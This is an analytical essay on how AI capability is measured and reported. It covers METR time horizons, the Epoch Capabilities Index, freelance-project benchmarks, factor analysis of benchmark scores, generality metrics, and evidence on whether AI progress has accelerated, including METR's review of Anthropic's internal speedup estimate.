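METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few people or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves were less reliable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because those people would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours.

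Doubling times are steadier because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount also multiplies all the horizons by that amount, leaving their ratios unchanged. An error that varies with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, and those people finished in eight hours what would take a typical professional 16, the horizons of recent models are too short and growth has been faster than the chart shows.

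### Converting ECI scores into hours

Ho and colleagues compared the capability estimates from their Rosetta Stone fit with METR's time horizons. A straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation. Forecasters can therefore estimate a horizon for a model that METR has not tested. But any claim that progress is speeding up depends on whether capability follows the horizon or its logarithm.

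Comparing two models gives a rough conversion between ECI and time horizon. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2 and a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four ECI points. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double every 3.4 months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's update.

Individual conversions are much rougher. The same line gives GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 169, a horizon of about 95 hours, more than twice the working week that Faisal reports. Even within the range of the data, an R² of 0.85 means that a typical estimate will be off by a factor of about 2.2 if the horizons in the sample have a standard deviation of three doublings.

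### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

OpenAI and Google now publish figures on how well their models do the work that their employees give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with benchmark horizons converted from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and nine minutes for Google. Faisal also says the gap has roughly tripled since June.

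These ratios depend heavily on the 80% threshold, because some everyday assignments may be impossible regardless of length. An employee may forget to attach a file, for instance, or ask for something the software can't do. Suppose 19% of assignments are like this, and the example system with a two-hour horizon does as well as before on the rest. Its 80% horizon then drops from 24 minutes to 46 seconds, a factor of 32, while its 50% horizon drops only to about 70 minutes.

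Impossible tasks could therefore explain most of the gap at 80%, but the gap at 50% is also large. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while the estimate in METR's update is near 40 hours. The models and the kinds of work differ, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of ten times or more is hard to dismiss. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the kind in METR's original suite.

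Naam concludes that forecasters should now rely on real-world data. That seems right for judging how much office work a model can take over. For comparing models over several years, benchmarks still have an advantage because evaluators can keep the tasks the same. Employees choose which tasks to delegate and may choose harder ones as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

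### Counting completed freelance projects

Paid work can serve as a unit without anyone timing it. In the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, AI agents attempt real freelance projects. The score is the percentage of projects on which graders judge the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. Because the professional's work sets the standard, readers can understand a score without knowing anything about other systems.

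The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In results Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Astra has a horizon of about a working week, so a model that can often finish a week of well-specified programming may still fail most of the projects that clients pay freelancers to do.

The index can saturate like any other percentage. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a gain of 3.3 in log-odds, and another gain of the same size would take the score to 95%. The practical limit may be lower still, because some project briefs are ambiguous, graders can disagree about quality, and a second human professional would not match the first on every project.

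The percentage of projects completed is also different from the percentage of total pay earned. If a system completes nine jobs worth $100 each and fails one worth $9,100, it has completed 90% of the projects but earned only 9% of the pay. Weighting projects by price would delay saturation if the most expensive projects are also the hardest, but a few expensive projects could then determine most of the score.

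Replacing old projects with current ones from a freelance marketplace would keep the test up to date, but AI also changes what clients pay people to do. Suppose a system can do 40 of the 100 projects on offer, and clients start using it for 30 of those instead of advertising them. It can do only 10 of the 70 that remain, so its score on a fresh sample drops from 40% to 14% even though the system is the same. Keeping some of the original projects in the test would show that the drop came from a change in the market.

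## One number or a profile: what the evidence says and how to report both

A single score hides gaps like the one between GPT-6 Astra's results on long programming tasks and on paid freelance projects. A domain profile shows these gaps by giving a separate result for each domain, but readers can't use it to rank two systems unless one is ahead in every domain.

### Two systems with the same average

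Suppose two systems take tests in four domains.

| System | Programming | Law | Mathematics | Finding software flaws | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

A law firm should prefer X. A developer deciding what to release to the public should worry more about Y, because attackers could use Y to break into other people's software. The average score doesn't help with either decision.

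Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its Epoch Capabilities Index despite being very capable in its field. Almost none of the index's benchmarks test cybersecurity, so a model that improved only at hacking would hardly raise its score. Reporting a profile of separate scores spares designers from deciding how many points in law are worth one point in mathematics.

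The best argument for a single number is that profiles are hard to maintain over time. A model from 2019 and one from 2026 have almost no tests in common, so each domain would need its own chain of overlapping tests to connect them, with fewer tests and larger errors than a combined scale. Forecasters would have ten short, noisy series instead of one long one. Profiles also make it easy to choose a flattering comparison, since most leading models come first in something. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't capture everything a model can do, but they used one because it was simple and they wanted to see whether the results would be informative.

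How much information a single number loses is partly an empirical question. If systems that do well in one domain nearly always do well in the others, a profile adds little to the single number.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Factor analysis, which grew out of this observation, looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between each pair of tests. A test's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores rise with that factor. If one factor accounts for most of the shared variation, researchers call it a general factor. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, including variation specific to a single test.

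If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With 12 tests, that is 8% when r is zero, 54% when r is 0.5 and 82% when r is 0.8. So a first component with 80% of the variance shows little more than an average correlation of about 0.8 between the tests. Even random numbers have a largest component, so researchers often keep only components larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

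### One dominant factor among recent models

The most detailed recent test is *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Zhu tested whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

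The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. However, with only 96 configurations, a second factor had to account for about 13% of the total variance to stand out from random data, and the largest candidate accounted for about 8%. The result is good evidence against a large second factor, but it does not rule out a small one.

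Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. On a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points with the average to 6.5 with the factors. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. The improvement was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, so what the average misses is not specific to economic work.

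This result depends on the prediction method. The three factors did better than the plain average with linear methods, which add up weighted predictors, but worse with methods built from decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups. The tree methods made larger errors with either set of predictors, so the linear results deserve more weight, but Zhu had not chosen a method in advance. Zhu also left the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors each time, so the test can't show whether the economic group as a whole adds information.

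*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar pattern, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. Among sets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. A model's scores on five benchmarks could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

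That is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to run a test. It is less useful for choosing between leading models, which often differ by less than four points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running because it can show where a model fails or whether it saw the questions in training.

Studies have found different numbers of factors. Zhu's review of earlier work includes analyses that found one, three and eight. These analyses used different tests, models and rules for deciding which factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover enough kinds of ability.

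### How much of the factor is age or size?

Children aged six to sixteen would show a strong general factor on almost any set of school tests, because the older ones do better at everything. Models released over several years are more like these children than like a group of adults. If release date accounts for three-quarters of the variation in each of 12 skills, and the skills are otherwise unrelated, every pair of skills will have a correlation of 0.75 and the first principal component will account for 77% of the variance. But among models released on the same day, performance on one skill would not predict performance on the others.

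Zhu's 79.4% is close to that figure, so it matters how much of the real factor comes from release dates. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is very uncertain because there were so few configurations, and its 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. One factor still dominated after the adjustment, which suggests that models released at the same time also differ in general ability.

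Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the role of model size using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

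Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size, two large factors replace the dominant one and explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But that model also converts the scores to a scale similar to log-odds. When Kearns converted the scores without including size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, so the change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the factor. Size could also predict scores because it contributes to general ability, just as age predicts children's arithmetic scores because older children really are better at arithmetic.

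A factor that follows release date is useful for measuring progress, since the aim is to describe how newer systems differ from older ones. It is less informative about two models released in the same month. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models from the same period and look at the separate benchmarks as well as the index.

How designers calculate the general score also matters. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted unseen answers, whereas a plain average mixes these factors together. The general factor rose with model size in much the same way across benchmarks and groups of models, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores. This favours an estimated general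 ability, like the ECI, over a simple average.

### What the first factor leaves out

Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in the data behind the ECI. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, less than in Zhu's data. The two analyses used different benchmarks, and Burnham had to estimate many missing scores.

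The second component gave positive weights to tests in which an AI agent does office tasks or operates a computer, and negative weights to tests of video and visual understanding and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness".

This component was only just distinguishable from noise, but later results show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' results in each domain with their general ECI. In most generations, the models have done better than expected at software engineering. Their weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. The pattern seems to result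 from Anthropic's priorities, which can change.

People fit a single scale less well than Claude does. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. An ordinary person therefore ranks above those models on the puzzles but below them on the science questions, and a single scale can't produce both orders, whatever difficulties and slopes are chosen.

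In August 2026, researchers fitted an extended version of the index that estimates four abilities for each test taker instead of one, and they included groups of people among the test takers. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The leading models ranked above every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge, but still ranked below human experts on abstract puzzles.

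The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than the single scale did. It also needed extra assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. One was that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The raw scores alone show that people and models have different profiles, but the exact distances between them are much less certain.

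People and models can also fail at the same task for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues had both play a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had a full record, yet several scored close to zero on a hard version that used images. Across the study's three tests, only two of the ten models had trouble with the same conditions as people.

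Factor analysis can also miss an ability completely, because it detects only abilities that the benchmarks test and that the models differ on. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) therefore treats the number of dimensions it finds as a lower bound. If every system in a dataset scores zero on an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did on long-term memory storage, the scores don't vary and the ability can't appear as a factor, however important it is.

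### Could the general factor weaken?

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it make their models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

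Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive because that training might also improve other skills. A better test would be to find a skill that no developer has trained for and check whether it improves with general ability, but outsiders can't easily identify such a skill because they don't know what is in the training data.

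The answer matters for forecasts. If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor reflects how companies currently build models, and it will last only as long as developers keep investing in every domain. A company that trained a model mainly for biology could then produce a system whose general score is a poor guide to its abilities.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the factor has already started to split. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests usually accounts for 40–60%.

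The later figure comes from four models. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer describes such results as provisional. Zhu's much larger 2026 sample uses different tests, but its first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance, so there is little sign yet that the general factor has collapsed.

### Reporting generality as a second number

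A general factor describes a group of systems, so it doesn't measure how general any one of them is. Adding many copies of an unusual specialist to the data would change the factor even if the other systems stayed the same. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving each system two numbers that don't depend on the other systems. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, and generality is how consistently it succeeds on tasks below that difficulty.

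The calculation starts with the system's success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next step is to calculate the spread:

S = √(2 ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Solving hard tasks while failing easy ones increases the spread and so lowers generality.

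Suppose three systems attempt equal numbers of tasks in four bands of difficulty, each one unit wide.

| System | Easiest band | Second band | Third band | Hardest band | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Typical | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 2 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

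All three systems solve half of the tasks and have the same capability. A user can safely give the steady system any task in the first two bands but would have to check all of the erratic system's work.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found examples of this difference in a test of finding the missing letter in a series. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed on simple ones with other patterns. They had high capability but lower generality than most people. The researchers then compared capability with a rescaled version of generality in 13 sets of results, from chess programs to orangutans. In 12 of them the correlation was between −0.32 and 0.32, so reporting generality as well as capability usually adds information.

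METR's two time horizons contain similar information. If two systems both have a 50% horizon of two hours, one with an 80% horizon of one hour is more consistent than one with an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

The main problem is choosing how to measure difficulty. If it is measured by how hard tasks are for people, a model that fails at visual puzzles children can solve will look erratic. If it is estimated from AI results, as in the ECI, the same puzzles may count as hard, and the failures will then look normal. Generality also doesn't show which domain the failures are in, so it can't replace a profile.

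### Choosing what to publish

The time between two models largely determines how much detail a comparison needs. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, leading models three years apart differ by about 42 points. A model that is 5 points better at mathematics than expected from its general score is about four months ahead of the general trend in that subject. That lead hardly affects the three-year comparison, but it can reverse the order in mathematics of two current models whose general scores are 3 points apart. A general score with an uncertainty range is enough for most long-run charts, but buyers choosing between current models also need the profile.

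Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes one way to publish a single number and a profile on the same scale. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then recalculates a model's capability using only its scores in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. Each domain must have at least two benchmarks. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, its expected score is 73%, compared with the 62% its general ECI would predict.

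These domain scores can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than programming, because the fit sets a benchmark's difficulty according to the general ability of the models that can do it. Suppose models advance twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else. Newer models will solve much harder problems, but the fit will give those problems a difficulty close to the models' general ECI, so a typical Math ECI will rise only as fast as the general one. Readers can still use domain scores to spot a sudden jump or a change in one company's strengths.

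For cybersecurity, Epoch AI adds 34 benchmarks that are not in the general index and fits them together with those that are, so it can give a cyber score to a model that has no general ECI. A domain that matters for safety should have its own tests even if it gets no weight in the headline number.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for six fields, including law, healthcare and finance. The weights reflect how often each capability comes up in a field's real tasks. Avoiding invented facts makes up 15% of the legal index but 5% of the strategy and operations index. Readers can judge whether such weights suit a particular job, but weights for general intelligence are much harder to judge. The six indices are not independent, because they all include the same test of multi-step office work.

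Publishing a system's lowest domain score makes sense when failure in any domain would be unacceptable, for example if the system works without supervision. But measurement error biases the lowest score downward. If a system's true score is 70 in each of ten domains and each measurement has a standard error of 5, its lowest score will average about 62. Adding ten more such domains reduces that average to about 61 without any change in the system. Evaluators should keep the number of domains fixed and report the uncertainty.

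For dangerous abilities, the highest score matters more than the lowest. System Y's score of 90 for finding software flaws is a reason for safeguards regardless of its score in law, so an evaluator should compare that result with a separate safety threshold and leave it out of any average.

Evaluators can also publish the residuals, which are the differences between a model's actual scores and the scores its general ability predicts. If the ECI predicts 62% on a benchmark and a model scores 35%, the gap of 27 points is nearly three times the typical noise. If a model has 40 results, about two will miss by more than twice the noise by chance, so one large residual is weak evidence. Several large residuals in the same domain are a good reason to investigate. The cause may be a real strength or weakness, leaked questions, or a harness that doesn't suit the model, so evaluators should check the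 test before drawing conclusions about the model.

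## Whether the number can show progress speeding up or slowing down

People use charts of general scores to judge the pace of progress as well as to compare models. The two best-known charts give very different impressions of that pace. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, even though both cover much the same models.

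Three OpenAI models show the size of the disagreement. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, o1 about 21 months later and GPT-5 eight months after that. Understanding AI gives their time horizons as 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours. Their ECI scores are 126.2, 142.7 and 150.

| Average gain per month | GPT-4 to o1 | o1 to GPT-5 | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.2 times as fast |
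| Minutes of time horizon | 1.7 | 17.5 | 10 times as fast |
| Doublings of time horizon | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.7 times as fast |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, but they show different paces of progress because pace depends on the relative sizes of gains. Comparing those sizes makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability.

### How the assumed curve sets the size of a step

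In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps in this sense. He compares the problem to judging footballers by how fast they run. Faster players tend to be better, so sprint times are some evidence of which of two players is better, but they can't show how much better, because footballing ability isn't proportional to speed. A test that is only loosely related to an ability can still rank people by it, but the relationship must be almost exact for the test to show how far apart they are.

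The gaps between models' ECI scores depend on the logistic curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. Epoch AI chose this curve by convention and could instead have used a clipped line, on which the benchmark score rises evenly with capability from 0 to 100% and is flat beyond those limits. With the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes 4.7 times as much improvement in capability as going from 50% to 60%, while with the clipped line both take the same amount.

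Results can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess statisticians replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI results haven't settled the question yet. In a comparison Lewis cites, the logistic curve and the clipped line fitted the benchmark data about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). The curves differ most near 0 and 100%, where the data are least informative.

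Lewis considers the choice between these curves a fairly minor problem, because it changes the gaps between similar models but hardly affects the overall results. A more serious problem is that the fit assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. An evaluator could move the third model to 5 and redraw every benchmark's curve so that a capability of 5 earns the score that 3 earned before. The predicted scores would all stay the same, but the gain from the second model to the third would be three times the gain from the first to the second. Only the rule that every curve must be logistic prevents this. Without that rule, the data would determine only the order of the models.

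In a stricter model, where all benchmarks also have the same slope, steps are equal in the sense that each one multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test. But these are steps in the ability to answer test questions. A student who gets six questions out of ten right has 2.25 times the odds of success of one who gets four right, but hardly anyone would conclude that the first student is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

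### Does exponential growth in hours mean exponential growth in ability?

Lewis argues that a time horizon has these problems too, even though it has a real zero and a familiar unit. On METR's task suite, each extra six percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the raw score appear as exponential growth on METR's chart.

Lewis suggests that this happens because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Suppose four tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty and take a person 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. A system that masters one more task each year improves steadily, yet its horizon grows tenfold a year. Psychologists have found that people's response times fit this pattern fairly well, with differences in ability multiplying or dividing the time a task takes. METR found that its own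 engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it hired on tasks from METR's code.

This evidence supports measuring time in multiples, but it doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. The psychologists' difficulty scale also comes from a statistical model, so it has the same weakness as the ECI. Lewis accepts that the choice between hours and their logarithm is partly a matter of interpretation.

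Treating the hours as amounts of ability has strange consequences. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes. That 426-minute gain would make one version update a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The two estimates are imprecise, but any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in its latest seven months than in its whole earlier history.

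The horizon is a loose guide to productivity too, although somebody interested only in useful work might accept it because employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis notes that the horizon rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies of programmers went from finding that AI slowed them by 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by 20%.

The curve fitting can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes cuts its estimated 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The same change raises the 80% horizon, as it should.

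### Comparing the gaps between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

The impressions of people who used GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 offer a rough test of a scale. Many were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimated that the later step was larger, possibly twice as large. According to Lewis, it was about 30 times as large when measured in minutes of time horizon.

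Ho and colleagues suggest that their estimates for the earliest models may be unreliable because few results exist for those models. They also note that OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so GPT-5 may have seemed a smaller advance than it was. Lewis thinks there may be nothing to explain, since the units of the fitted scale need not match anyone's sense of improvement.

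Intuition about how much models have improved is a weak test of the scale, because it depends on what people used the models for and which model they had used last. It can still rule out absurd scales. If an evaluator raised every ECI score to the 250th power, the models would stay in the same order, but the latest one would account for nearly all of AI's measured progress. Lewis agrees that equal gains on the ordinary ECI come closer to representing equal progress than they would on that scale, but doesn't think they come close enough to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

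### What happened in 2024?

Ho and colleagues developed a method for detecting acceleration in their capability estimates. It fits two straight lines to the leading models' scores, chooses the date at which the lines meet, and compares their slopes. On the real data, the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before that date and by 0.689 units a year (about 16 points) after it, which is 1.95 times as fast.

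Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in pace within two or three months if all models sped up. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. At that average rate, even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that the pace has doubled from 20% to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

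METR's time horizons seem to confirm the change. *METR Time Horizons* reports that they grew about 3.3-fold a year on the old trend and now grow about tenfold a year. The pace therefore rose from 1.7 to 3.3 doublings a year, a factor of 1.9, which is almost the same increase as in Ho and colleagues' estimates.

Lewis offers another explanation for this agreement. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which those models were expected to excel. If the ECI gives these tests more influence, part of what looks like faster general improvement in newer models will be improvement in reasoning. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep if the fit omits its penalty for extreme values.

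METR's suite contains a similar change. The shortest quarter of its tasks are mostly single programming actions, while most of the others need many steps. Small improvements matter more on long tasks. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%. Lewis found that improvement sped up at about the point where the leading models had mastered the single actions and moved on to longer tasks. The acceleration in both charts could therefore come from a switch to tests that separate reasoning models more sharply.

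Lewis calls this far from conclusive. The benchmarks may really have become steeper, in which case the ECI's formula would account for it and the acceleration would be real. Older benchmarks may also look shallow only because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near 100%. Lewis looked up some release dates by hand, arbitrarily chose the start of 2024 as the dividing line, and did not refit the index separately to older and newer benchmarks.

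Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found a clear acceleration in several of them. According to Lewis, the ECI, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks accelerated, but WeirdML did not. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so its steady trend fits Lewis's explanation, although one benchmark is weak evidence either way. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

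The simulations can't settle the dispute because Ho and colleagues assumed that the difficulty of new benchmarks rose at a constant rate. They did not test what happens if benchmark designers change what they measure at the same time as the models change. There is strong evidence that progress on checkable reasoning tasks has sped up, but weaker evidence that the pace of general progress has doubled.

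### Scales that predict, and scales that measure

A scale can be useful for forecasting even if its units are only a convention. For example, a forecaster who assumed that the horizon would keep growing by as many minutes per month as it did from o1 to GPT-5 would have predicted a horizon of just under 5 hours six months after GPT-5. Assuming a constant doubling time instead would have given about 9 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, so the forecast based on doublings was closer. The forecaster wouldn't have needed to assume that each doubling was an equal gain in ability.

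Capability estimates from the ECI's method predict the logarithm of METR's horizons better than most individual benchmarks. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the typical benchmark among the 18 with enough results to test. This is good evidence that the scale captures something useful, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability, because a scale with a curved relationship to "true" capability could produce the same predictions.

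Early thermometers had a similar problem, as Lewis points out. Suppose a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with evenly spaced marks between. If the two liquids expand differently, the alcohol thermometer might read 44 when the mercury one reads 50. Both still read higher in the hotter of two baths. But if a bath warms by 50 degrees on the mercury scale in each of two equal periods, from 0 to 100, the mercury thermometer shows steady heating, while the alcohol one rises 44 degrees and then 56, so the heating appears to speed up.

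Nobody could check either thermometer against the true temperature without a better thermometer. Scientists used imperfect instruments to improve their theories, then used those theories to build better instruments. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this process in *Inventing Temperature*, which Lewis draws on.

Within three families of LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. On average, ten times as much computation added about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points. A stable relationship of this kind could give the units an independent meaning. So far it isn't stable, since the gain ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46 units across the families, each with only four models.

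Lewis doubts that AI researchers will succeed as physicists did with temperature. Different liquids expand in nearly the same way, so thermometers made with them had only slightly different scales, whereas AI growth can look linear or exponential depending on whether it is measured by the ECI or the time horizon. Thermometer makers could also calibrate against freezing and boiling points, and AI has few comparable fixed points. However, evaluators can reset a model and test it repeatedly without tiring it, which nobody can do with a person.

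### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The pace of progress helps determine when part of Anthropic's safety policy applies. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold is met when two conditions hold. The first is that the company sees, or expects to see, its models improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

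In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its progress but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right, since no available measure of progress could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

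METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff, and published the results on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

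The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. According to METR, this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

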